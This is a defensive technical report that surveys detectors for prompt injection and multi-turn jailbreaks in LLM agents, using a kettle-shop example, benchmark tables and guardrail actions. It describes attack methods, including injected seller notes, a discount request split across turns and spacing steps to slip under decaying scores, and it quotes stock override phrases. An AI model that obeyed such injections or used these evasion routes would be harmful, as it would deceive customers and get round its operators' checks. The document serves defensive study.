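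In Cloud APIM's examples, a question about the number of customers in Asia scores 0, a message claiming that all previous instructions are false scores 90, and a command to ignore everything earlier scores 95. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the guardrail blocks a score equal to the threshold. A developer would need to test this, because language models tend to give round numbers and many messages could score exactly 90.

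These scores aren't probabilities either. A score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of such messages are attacks, and another model might give the same message an 80. Changing the model or rewording its instructions can therefore change the false positive rate, even at the same threshold.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, used a more precise method. The judging model received the user's request and one tool result, with the question of whether the result was trying to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score came from the probabilities the model assigned to the first word of its answer:

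$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

This gives a continuous score without prompting the model to generate a number, but the developer needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial APIs don't provide.

The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question it is given. Liu's question would probably work well on the seller's note, since the customer didn't ask for a recommendation. It would work less well on an injection that only changes how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by making it reply in encoded text. As with AlignmentCheck, an injection may also mislead the judge.

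Language models also take longer than small classifiers. In Li and Liu's test, GPT-4o caught 79.1% of attacks and took 7.9 seconds per text, while their own classifier caught 77.4% and took 15 milliseconds. Newer models respond faster, though OpenAI's tool-call check still takes more than a second.

### Meta's experiment with detectors split by role

Because fast classifiers and slower language models make different mistakes, a guardrail can give each the messages it suits. Meta tested this on existing records of complete runs, called traces, from AgentDojo's public leaderboard. The traces came from ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model had gone through all the tasks twice, once without attacks and once with an injection planted in the tool results.

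Meta went through each trace one message at a time, as a guardrail would during a live conversation. Prompt Guard 2 86M scanned the user and tool messages, and AlignmentCheck scanned the assistant messages, using Llama 4 Maverick as the judge. If either detector raised an alarm at any point, Meta flagged the whole trace.

A flagged trace counted as a successful defence in the runs with attacks, even if the attack had originally worked, and as a failed task in the runs without attacks, even if the agent had originally completed the task.

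| | No guardrail | Prompt Guard 2 86M | AlignmentCheck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 17.6% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.75% |
| Task success | 47.7% | 47.0% | 43.1% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard stopped 57% of the attacks that would have succeeded and flagged only about 1.5% of the successful harmless runs. AlignmentCheck stopped 84% of the attacks but flagged nearly 10% of those harmless runs. It was also slower. In a sample trace that Meta published, it took 0.86 seconds to judge the first step and 1.49 seconds to judge the second.

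The two detectors missed some of the same attacks. Prompt Guard alone missed 43% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck alone missed 16%. If their misses had been independent, both together would have missed about 7%, leaving an attack success rate of 1.2%, but the measured rate was 1.75%. Adding Prompt Guard to AlignmentCheck still reduced successful attacks by about two fifths and task success by less than half a percentage point, a good trade for a classifier that runs in a tenth of a second.

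Prompt Guard's result also depends on its threshold. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo, Meta set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced task success by 3%. Prompt Guard's 86M model then prevented 81.2% of attacks and its 22M model 78.4%, compared with 22.2% for a popular open classifier from the security company ProtectAI.

Replaying stored traces takes little compute and tests every detector on the same messages, but it doesn't show what happens after an alarm. A live agent might drop a poisoned web page and finish the task from other sources, so the real loss of task success could be smaller than in Meta's figures. The real number of successful attacks could be larger, because Meta counted an alarm at any point in the trace as a successful defence, which would include an alarm raised after the agent had already emailed the data to the attacker.

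Some false alarms also don't show up in the task success figures. The agents failed 52.3% of the harmless tasks without a guardrail, and a false alarm in one of those runs didn't change the outcome. A shop whose assistant normally succeeds would lose more tasks at the same false positive rate.

All the attacks followed a single AgentDojo template called "important instructions". Meta acknowledges that this is a narrow class of attack and that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied ones. A classifier that recognises known wording is well suited to a fixed template, but the seller's line about the deluxe kettle would be much harder for it to detect.

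Meta also didn't compare its division by role with any alternative, such as having Prompt Guard scan assistant messages too, so the experiment supports using the two detectors together but can't show how much of the benefit came from matching each detector to particular roles. Scanning user messages probably contributed little, because the injections were all in tool results.

### False alarms on text that mentions injection

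A detector that recognises the wording of attacks can flag harmless messages that contain similar wording, an error researchers call over-defence. For example, a customer might forward a strange product note to the shop and ask whether it is an attempt to trick the assistant. Her message would quote the attack in full, so the detector could easily flag it. It could also flag a programmer's question about ignoring a compiler warning or a student's essay on AI security.

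Li and Liu built a test for it called NotInject. They compared how often words appear in known attacks and in harmless prompts. If $R_m(w)$ is a word's rank by frequency in the attacks (with 1 for the most common) and $R_b(w)$ is its rank in the harmless prompts, then

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

is large for words that are much more common in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these trigger words, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. Since every sentence is harmless, any alarm is a false positive.

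The results below are from 2024, and some of these products have changed since. Li and Liu took the other harmless texts and the attacks from public benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
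| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged all but three of the 339 sentences. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one, but it is a general safety model and missed most of the attacks, so a good NotInject score means little without the model's recall on attacks. To find out why ProtectAI's classifier made these errors, Li and Liu examined its attention weights on a question about ignoring a warning in some code. The weights were concentrated on the word "ignore", with little weight on the rest of the sentence.

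Li and Liu designed the training of their own classifier, InjecGuard, to remove this habit. After a first round of training, they gave it each token in its vocabulary separately. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged showed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the method under a new name, *PIGuard*, at a leading conference on language processing.

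The test may overstate how well this method works, because the same model wrote both the extra training texts and the NotInject sentences, in both cases by combining one, two or three suspicious words. Shire and Kim found that this kind of training, which adds harmless texts with attack-like features, almost eliminated false alarms on similar texts they had made themselves. But most false alarms remained on security-related prompts from public collections, and adding more of the same training data didn't solve the problem.

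One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the public prompts. None of the detectors they trained, at any of the thresholds or in any of the five training runs for each design, achieved an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so a kettle shop should expect a much lower rate, though a company that sells security software might not.

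Other tests from 2026 show the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the share of NotInject sentences flagged by Granite, a guardrail model from IBM, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's share rose from zero to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper proposes, flagged none. All three did much better than most of the 2024 classifiers, although they look for unsafe content in general, as Llama Guard 3 does.

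*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested the injection scanner from LLM Guard, an open collection of guardrails, on a set that mixed real attacks with harmless prompts in similar language. At a false positive rate of 1%, the scanner caught none of the attacks, and at 5% it caught 0.29%. The harmless prompts evidently scored as high as the attacks, so no threshold could usefully separate them.

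### Independent tests on tool results

NotInject consists of ordinary sentences, but much of the text an agent's detector checks is database records and confirmation messages. In a comparison published in October 2026, Liu tested 15 detectors on such records and messages. To get harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without any language model or attack and recorded the results. Liu then planted injections in the simulated data and ran the same calls again. Any result that differed from the clean version contained an injection.

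The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu added attacks to its product names, because a marketplace seller could write those. This is very close to the kettle shop's situation, although the attacks were more explicit than a polite recommendation. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The false positive rates in the table are at each detector's default threshold. The recall figures are at the threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1% on each benchmark.

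| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | Recall, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.6% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
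| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – | 55.3% | 5.4% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Meta's claim that version 2 produces fewer false alarms holds up well on both agent benchmarks. However, the 86M model's recall fell from 97.5% on Meta's private test to between 10.4% and 69.4% here, at the same false positive rate. Part of the gap comes from the narrower definition, because many of BIPIA's hidden instructions are to do an unrelated task or change the format, and may not refer to earlier instructions.

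PIGuard led on BIPIA and did well on NotInject, but it flagged nearly 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, including a short confirmation that a password had been updated, which it scored 1.00. If a single false alarm stopped a task, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless tasks.

Liu traced these differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its result on that benchmark is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar text. The set also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those from its training set and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it in a different kind of text. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on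 inputs like those an agent receives. Liu searched for exact copies and found no overlap between its training data and any of the three benchmarks.

A team can't choose a detector from a single leaderboard. Detector rankings by recall were almost unrelated between AgentDojo and BIPIA, and only weakly related between the two agent benchmarks. False positive rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, but not between tool results and ordinary text. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless results. The shop should collect its own order records, plant test injections in the product notes, and compare detectors on those.

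Extra context can make a classifier less accurate. Sheltron accepts markers for a text's role and source, which most small classifiers can't do. It can also accept the user's goal, though its developers don't document this use. When Liu supplied the goal, false positives on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7% and recall fell from 95.2% to 65.4%. A classifier probably has to be trained with user goals before it can use them.

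Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard, meaning further training on text from the developer's own application. This can improve recall, but it can also bring back the false positives that version 2 was meant to remove. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), fine-tuning the 86M model raised its recall on attacks hidden in Wikipedia text, but also raised its false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at or below 3% for the other kinds of text in the test, so an overall average could have hidden the problem. A shop that fine-tunes a detector should check the false positive rate separately for customer messages, product notes and any other source it screens.

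Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and describes the recall figures as upper bounds. Attackers who adapt to a detector can often get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this for published defences, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found it for jailbreak detectors, whose recall fell to nearly zero.

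## Detecting attacks spread over several turns

An attacker can get past a detector that judges each message separately by spreading the attack over several messages that all look ordinary. Suppose a customer wants a discount that a kettle shop hasn't offered. She asks the shop's AI assistant whether loyal customers ever get money off, then how a manager would word the approval, and then for a sample approval. In her fourth message, she asks the assistant to add her order number to the sample and treat it as final.

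Any curious customer might send the first three messages. The fourth means little by itself, because "it" refers to text in the assistant's last reply. Together, the four messages are a prompt injection, because they are meant to make the model act on an approval that only the shop can give. Even a more accurate single-message detector might miss the attack, because no one message contains all the evidence.

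Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this kind of failure Conversational Risk Accumulation. Their definition compares two scores for each exchange $t_i$, meaning a user message and the reply to it. The score $g(t_i)$ uses only that exchange, while $G(t_i \mid S_{1 \dots i-1})$ also uses the conversation before it. With alarm thresholds $\tau$ and $\theta$, a conversation that violates the policy belongs to this class if

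$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \dots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

Whether a conversation qualifies therefore depends on the single-exchange detector. If a better detector flagged the request for a sample approval, the shop's example would no longer qualify.

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports when its own detector first refused a request from X-Teaming, an attack program that uses several language models to plan a conversation. The detector stopped only 18.0% of the attacks on one model and 29.1% of those on another at the first message. It stopped most of the rest at the second. So the first message often looks harmless, but the second might have looked suspicious even to a detector that hadn't seen the first.

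### A running score with decay

A simple way to combine evidence is to keep a total that fades over time. Let $s(t)$ be a detector's score for the customer's message number $t$. The running score starts at zero and follows

$$r(t) = 0.8\, r(t-1) + s(t)$$

with an alarm when $r(t)$ reaches 1.0. If the four messages about the discount score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40, the running score is 0.30, 0.59, 0.87 and then 1.10. The alarm comes at turn four, though a single-message threshold of 0.5 would have let every message through.

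The decay factor of 0.8 removes a fifth of the old total with each new message, so about half of a score remains three messages later. Without decay, the total could only grow, and almost any conversation would set off the alarm if it lasted long enough. At 0.8, if every message scores $s$, the total approaches a limit of $s/(1-0.8)$, or $5s$, so a conversation that scores less than 0.20 on each message never reaches 1.0.

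A harmless conversation that scores 0.25 on every message does reach the alarm threshold. The running score is 0.99 after seven messages and 1.04 after eight, so the eighth message triggers the alarm even though it is no more suspicious than the first. The customer may only have been discussing a strange product note, which kept the detector's scores slightly raised.

The table shows what happens under other settings if the attacker keeps sending messages that score 0.40.

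| Decay factor | Threshold | Alarm in the attack | Alarm in the harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | Turn 5 | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | Turn 6 | Never |

The last two settings avoid flagging the harmless customer but increase the time to detection, which is the number of turns before the alarm. In the shop's case, even one extra turn is too many, because the assistant may confirm the discount in its reply to the fourth message. An average time to detection can also mislead if it covers only the attacks the detector caught, since a detector that catches only obvious attacks will look fast.

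Because the score decays, an attacker can avoid detection by spacing out the steps of an attack. If the customer sends two messages scoring zero between each step, the running score peaks at 0.74 and never triggers the alarm. A decay factor closer to 1 would make this harder, but would also flag more long, harmless conversations.

### Giving the detector more of the conversation

A guardrail can give the detector the newest message and some earlier ones together, instead of adding up separate scores. A window of four messages ending with the customer's last request would include the sample approval, but not her opening question about discounts.

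Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) used this design as a baseline in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the last four messages of each conversation and had it classify them as safe or a jailbreak. Their test set contains 8,182 safe conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks, with a median length of eight messages. The baseline had a recall of 36.2% and a false positive rate of 3.4%.

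The short window probably isn't the main problem. Hu and colleagues also had the same model examine the full conversation three times, once each for the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak tactics. When two of the three checks had to agree, recall was 37.0%, hardly better than with four messages. Counting a single positive check as an alarm raised recall to 47.1% and the false positive rate to 5.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 78.3% recall at the same false positive rate, so the choice of model mattered more than the amount of history.

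Mishra and colleagues found a similar gap between two models that read full transcripts. On a set of human-written attacks and ordinary chats, the area under the curve was 0.997 for Qwen3Guard and 0.695 for Llama Guard 3, although both had scored above 0.99 on synthetic conversations. (The paper also gives Qwen3Guard a false positive rate of 100% at 90% recall, which is impossible with an area above 0.95, so that figure must be an error or come from a different threshold.)

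A detector of this kind doesn't need a separate mechanism for combining turns, and the roles can be labels in the transcript. But it processes old messages again on every call, so the compute it needs grows with the length of the history, as with any whole-history scan.

### Accumulating risk from several signals

Mishra and colleagues wanted a lighter detector that updates a score after every exchange. Their framework measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose ($S_1$), how much sensitive information the replies have disclosed about people, organisations and places ($S_2$), and whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer ($S_3$). The roles matter here, because $S_2$ and $S_3$ come only from the assistant's replies. After scaling each signal to lie between 0 and 1, the default score is

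$$\text{CRA}(t) = 0.35\, \tilde{S}_1(t) + 0.45\, S_2(t) + 0.20\, \tilde{S}_3(t)$$

There is no decay term. The memory is in the signals themselves, for example in the record of everything disclosed so far.

The researchers tested the score on synthetic conversations of eight exchanges, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics. Of the 1,200 conversations, 240 were for the final test. Matching the lengths was sensible because in CoSafe, an older collection, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so a program can separate them perfectly just by counting messages.

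The weighted score had an area under the curve of 0.598, not much better than guessing. At 90% recall, it flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations. It did worst on attacks that piece together facts about a person. The harmless counterparts were conversations about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the replies in them named so many people and places that these conversations often scored higher than the attacks.

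The measure of drift has a related weakness. On real conversations with three user messages each, the weighted score was usually higher for ordinary chats than for attacks, because ordinary users change the subject. A customer who asks about delivery, returns and then limescale drifts far from her first question, while the attacker seeking a discount stays on one topic.

A small neural network called CRA-Net did much better with the same signals. For each exchange, it receives eight numbers, including the three signals, the length of the reply and any score from an existing single-turn filter, and uses them to update a hidden state. It flags a conversation when its estimated risk crosses a threshold. Its area under the curve was 0.993, and at 90% recall it flagged 0.8% of the harmless conversations. On average, it detected attacks 1.83 exchanges before the end.

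Part of that success came from recognising the templates behind the synthetic data. When Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the templates and retrained the network on the results, the area fell to 0.829. A variant trained to ignore which type of attack it was seeing had an area of 0.919 on both versions. Neither network handled unfamiliar attacks reliably. When the researchers left one of the three attack types out of the training data, the original network ranked attacks of that type below harmless conversations in two of the three cases.

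The threshold was even harder to transfer. The original network had a respectable area of 0.919 on the human-written attacks, but it caught only 20.7% of them at the threshold chosen on synthetic data. The variant flagged all 1,000 ordinary conversations in another sample at a threshold of 0.476, and none at 0.492. As with a single-message classifier, the shop would have to set the threshold on its own data.

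### Adding a language model's view of the history

THRD uses language-model judgements instead of word counts and distances. It rates the user's current request from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous. A separate check reads the conversation as a whole for signs of escalation, and another examines the model's replies for content that could help an attacker later. Writing $R_i$ for the rating of request $i$ and $\Omega_{i-1}$ for the combined result of the two other checks after the previous exchange, Ma and colleagues compute

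$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1}$$

THRD gives the history full weight when the current request gets the lowest rating, half weight at a rating of 3, and no weight at 5, where the request is already bad enough on its own. If $F_i$ hasn't fallen over three consecutive exchanges, THRD adds a fixed penalty. It answers normally if the final score is 2.0 or lower, answers with safety constraints if the score is above 2.0 but no higher than 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5.

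Without a defence, between 73% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the attack program, the set of harmful requests and the model. THRD cut this to between 0.2% and 4.0%. When Ma and colleagues removed the check on the whole conversation in one of these tests, success rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. This is better evidence for using history than the timing of the refusals is. Shuffling the earlier messages had a much smaller effect in a separate test, where success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. The content of the earlier messages apparently mattered more for detection than their exact order.

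After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. Removing this rule raised attack success from 1.6% to 5.2%, because attackers tried again after a refusal. But the rule is a serious problem for customers, since a single false alarm blocks the rest of their conversation. With THRD, the models refused 12.4% and 18.8% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 9.6% and 16.0% without it. That test uses single requests, so it doesn't measure how often a false alarm would cut off a long, harmless conversation.

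THRD also takes about 15 seconds per exchange with one model and 22 with the other on a single consumer graphics card, mostly to analyse the history. That delay is hard to justify for a question about a kettle, but the shop could reserve the check for requests to change an order or get a refund.

### Encoding each message, then the conversation

Hu and colleagues built a hierarchical transformer that works at two levels. A text encoder processes each message separately, with a marker for its role (user or assistant), and produces one vector that summarises the message and another for each token. A second, smaller network then compares the summaries, using their order and roles, and can also use the vectors for individual tokens. This lets it connect a request near the end with a phrase near the beginning. The model outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak and raises an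 alarm at 0.5.

This division saves a great deal of computation. At the detector's limit of 24 messages of 256 tokens each, a transformer processing them as one sequence compares $6{,}144^2$ pairs of tokens per layer, or about 37.7 million. Encoding the messages separately takes $24 \times 256^2$ comparisons per layer, or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively little. Since each message's encoding doesn't depend on the others, an application could also store it and encode only new messages on later calls.

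Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and removed close matches between the training and test data. On the test set described above, the detector had a recall of 92.1%, a precision of 95.9% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. Attacks make up 41.7% of that set. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, precision would be about 3%.

The researchers replaced the second network with a simple average of the message summaries to measure how much it contributed. Recall fell to 75.6%, and false positives rose to 4.6%. Comparing messages therefore helped considerably, but a detector that ignored their order still caught three quarters of the attacks. Some of the attacks were easier to catch because the test conversations hid one hostile message in an otherwise harmless chat. A good single-message detector might catch those too.

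The detector can miss attacks because it limits the length of its input. If a conversation has more than 24 messages, it drops the oldest, so an attacker could set up an attack in early messages and wait until they are dropped before completing it. It also cuts off every message after 256 tokens. That is enough for most customers' questions, but an instruction near the end of a long pasted document would not reach the network.

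### Checking rules about the order of events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a written definition of an attack instead of a network trained to recognise one. It first turns each exchange into a set of facts, drawn from 15 possible ones: six about the user's message, seven about the reply and two about the earlier conversation. Possible facts include that the user has a harmful aim, that the user asks the assistant to continue, and that the reply gives a specific method. Text matchers and fixed rules extract the facts, without a language model.

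Ten rules then define forbidden combinations. Four concern a single exchange and six concern two exchanges in a row. One of the latter, slightly simplified, is

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful aim} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{request to continue} \wedge \text{substantive help})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point in the conversation" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next exchange". To check the rule, the monitor waits until a user states a harmful aim. If the next exchange contains both a request to continue and a reply with substantive help, the monitor raises an alarm. Otherwise, it goes back to waiting, unless the user has stated a harmful aim again. Each alarm includes the rule, the exchanges and the words that triggered it, so a person reviewing a blocked conversation can see why it was blocked.

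All ten rules require evidence from the assistant's reply, so a user's request alone can't set off an alarm. SpecGuard therefore checks each reply before releasing it. This adds a delay of about 14 milliseconds per exchange, averaged over a large batch on an ordinary processor.

Li and colleagues tested it on three collections with 10,075 conversations in total.

| Test collection | Recall | False positive rate | Extra attacks caught by the two-exchange rules | Extra false alarms |
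|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 25 of 1,981 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 172 of 2,005 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 184 of 1,680 | 5 |

The two-exchange rules added few false alarms, but most of the recall came from the four single-exchange rules, which alone caught about 97%, 88% and 80% of the attacks. They have an advantage over a scan of the user's message because they also use the reply, where the harm becomes visible. The best of the four rival detectors caught between 49% and 63%, but it judged each exchange separately, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with the full history.

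Li and colleagues also plotted the share of all attacks detected by each point in the conversation. This measures time to detection more fairly than averaging over detected attacks, because missed attacks keep the curve below 100%. With the two-exchange rules on, SpecGuard had caught more attacks by the halfway point in all three collections.

The results are surprisingly good for a system based on text matchers, given how many attacks simple patterns miss in other tests. Li and colleagues developed the rules on other data and fixed them before the evaluation, which makes the results more credible. But the attacks were also fixed, and an attacker who knew the rules could rephrase a harmful aim so that the matchers missed it, or put an unrelated exchange between two steps that a rule detects only when they appear together.

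### Single-turn defences in conversations

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, August 2026) compares its own defence with six others, including two single-turn defences adapted to conversations. One adaptation was based on Self-Reminder, which works through the prompt, and the other on the Llama Guard 3 classifier. Across seven multi-turn attack methods, an average of 74.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model. TRACE reduced this to 14.5%. The strongest of the other six defences reduced it to 31.4%, so on average at least that share of attacks succeeded against each adaptation.

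TRACE changes the model itself instead of adding an outside guardrail. Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write an analysis before each reply. In it, the model lists signs of manipulation across the conversation, scores a harmless and a hostile interpretation of the user's intent, rates the risk from 1 to 5, and then chooses to answer, answer with caution or refuse. Considering both interpretations is meant to keep the model from refusing as soon as a sensitive topic comes up. In tests of excessive refusal, the model complied with an average of 93.3% of requests.

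Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a defence that works against one multi-turn attack can fail badly against another. They applied two single-turn defences, PROACT and SAGE, separately at every turn. PROACT held the success rate of Tempest, which searches through many possible conversations, to about 3% or less, close to THRD's result, but 24% to 67% of X-Teaming attacks still succeeded. With SAGE, X-Teaming succeeded more than 80% of the time on one model. SAGE also made the other model refuse 99.6% of harmless requests in the test of excessive caution.

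### From jailbreaks to injected instructions

These studies mainly examine multi-turn jailbreaks and provide little direct evidence on injected instructions. None of them tests attacks that arrive in tool results. Hu and colleagues' test set includes 318 conversations with prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, but the paper gives no separate result for them. The detector missed about 460 attacks in total, so it could have missed all 318 and still had the same recall.

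A running score is calculated the same way for any kind of attack. Comparing messages probably helps with other kinds of attack too, at least when one message gives meaning to another, as in the discount example. Kariyappa and Suh's near-perfect results on conflicts between distant messages support this somewhat, though each conflict was between two complete instructions, not fragments spread over several turns.

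The signals themselves are less likely to carry over, because most of them depend on harmful content or on a model's refusals.

| Design | Roles it uses | Why injected instructions are different |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational Risk Accumulation | Mostly the assistant's replies | A polite instruction may cause no drift, disclosure or change in refusals |
| THRD | User requests and assistant replies, checked separately | The request may be harmless while the attack is in a tool result |
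| Hierarchical transformer | User and assistant markers | It has no marker for tools and learned mainly from jailbreaks |
| SpecGuard | Separate facts for user and assistant | Its facts don't include instructions in tool results or unwanted tool calls |

Mishra and colleagues describe a type of attack close to injection. In "context poisoning", a user places false rules in the chat history, and later replies rely on them. Their benchmark doesn't include this attack. They also suggest treating tool calls and their results as part of the conversation, but they haven't tested that either.

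SpecGuard's method may be the easiest to extend, because a developer can write new rules without retraining a model. For the shop, a rule could look for an instruction in a tool result, followed at any later point by a matching action that the customer never requested:

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{instruction in tool result} \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{matching action} \wedge \neg\,\text{customer's request})\big)$$

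The formula is short, but text matchers would struggle to extract its facts from a line as polite as the seller's.

Several people can also write parts of one indirect injection. One seller's note might say that "premium service" means recommending the deluxe kettle, while another seller's note asks for premium service for every customer. A single running score for the whole conversation could connect the notes, but it would also count the sellers' suspicious text against the customer. Under THRD's rule, she would then get only refusals because of notes she never saw. Scoring each source separately would protect her but might miss an attack split between two sellers. None of these studies compares the two approaches.

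## Blocking, redacting or flagging a detected injection

Suppose a detector marks the seller's note in message 5 as an attack. The guardrail can refuse the whole request (block), remove the suspect text and send the rest to the model (redact), or record the detection and send everything unchanged (flag). Attacks are rare, so most alarms on the shop's traffic will be false even with a good detector. The guardrail's action determines how those false alarms affect honest customers.

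### What each action does

OpenRouter offers all three actions for its pattern-matching detector.

| Action | What the model receives | What the customer sees | What the shop's staff can find later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | A refusal, in whatever words the shop's application displays | The detection and the rejected request |
| Redact | The request, with a placeholder where the matched words were | A reply that may ignore part of what she wrote | The detection |
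| Flag | The original request | An ordinary reply | The detection |

If several guardrails apply to one request, the strictest action takes effect: block overrides redact, and redact overrides flag. A team testing a new guardrail in flag mode may therefore still see customers' requests refused if a company-wide guardrail blocks the same text.

Bedrock offers fewer options for prompt attacks. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guardrail can block, mask or only detect content, but it can mask only sensitive information such as names and email addresses. The developer can therefore either block an injection, which replaces the prompt with a message the developer wrote, or detect it, which only reports the finding in the trace.

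Bedrock also has an operation that only scores text. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, and the application's code then blocks the text, lets it through, tries again or sends it to a person. The shop could refuse a customer's message that scores 0.9 but send one that scores 0.7 to its staff. AWS calls the prompt-attack score a severity score, so 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of an attack.

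AWS's *Concepts* lists only three roles for messages in such a call: system, user and assistant. The shop would have to submit its order record under one of these, presumably user, and track separately that the text came from a tool. The operation gives exact positions for sensitive information but only a score for prompt attacks. The shop would have to submit the seller's note on its own to find out whether the note or the rest of the record caused a high score.

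The names of these settings can mislead. LiteLLM's "passthrough" setting for Cygnal still stops a detected attack, but it replaces the reply with a notice about the violation instead of returning an error. Its "mask" setting for Lakera's guardrail replaces only personal data, and a request containing an injection still gets an error. In Lakera's own results, "flagged" is only a verdict, and the application decides whether to block.

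### What redaction destroys or leaves behind

Redaction can fail to stop an attack. OpenRouter replaces only the words that match a pattern. Suppose the seller's note told the assistant to ignore all previous instructions and recommend the deluxe kettle. If the pattern matches only the first half, the model still receives the instruction to recommend the deluxe kettle, without the words that made it suspicious.

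Redaction can also miss phrases that blocking would catch. If a message has several text parts, OpenRouter joins them before it blocks or flags, but scans each part separately when it redacts. Redaction therefore misses a phrase split across two parts.

With disguised text, redaction usually removes too much. A phrase that matches only on the normalised copy has no exact position in the original, so OpenRouter removes the whole segment. If the phrase is in the arguments of a tool call, OpenRouter replaces every text value in those arguments, even those that didn't match. In the kettle conversation, that could erase the order number from message 4, and the model might repeat the lookup or ask the customer for a number she has already given. OpenRouter leaves numeric values and field names unchanged, so a disguised phrase in a field name survives.

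Removing a whole field is often better than removing words from it. If the shop's database returns the product note separately from the dispatch date, the application can drop the note and keep the date. No fragment of the attack remains, and the customer still learns when her kettle will arrive.

### How many alarms are false

Take a million messages to the shop, 1,000 of them attacks, and a detector with a recall of 97.5% at a false positive rate of 1%, as Meta reported for the larger Prompt Guard 2. The detector catches 975 attacks. It also wrongly marks 1% of the other 999,000 messages, which is 9,990. Its precision is

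$$\frac{975}{975 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.9\%$$

so about ten of every eleven alarms are false. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the messages are attacks, and the detector has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

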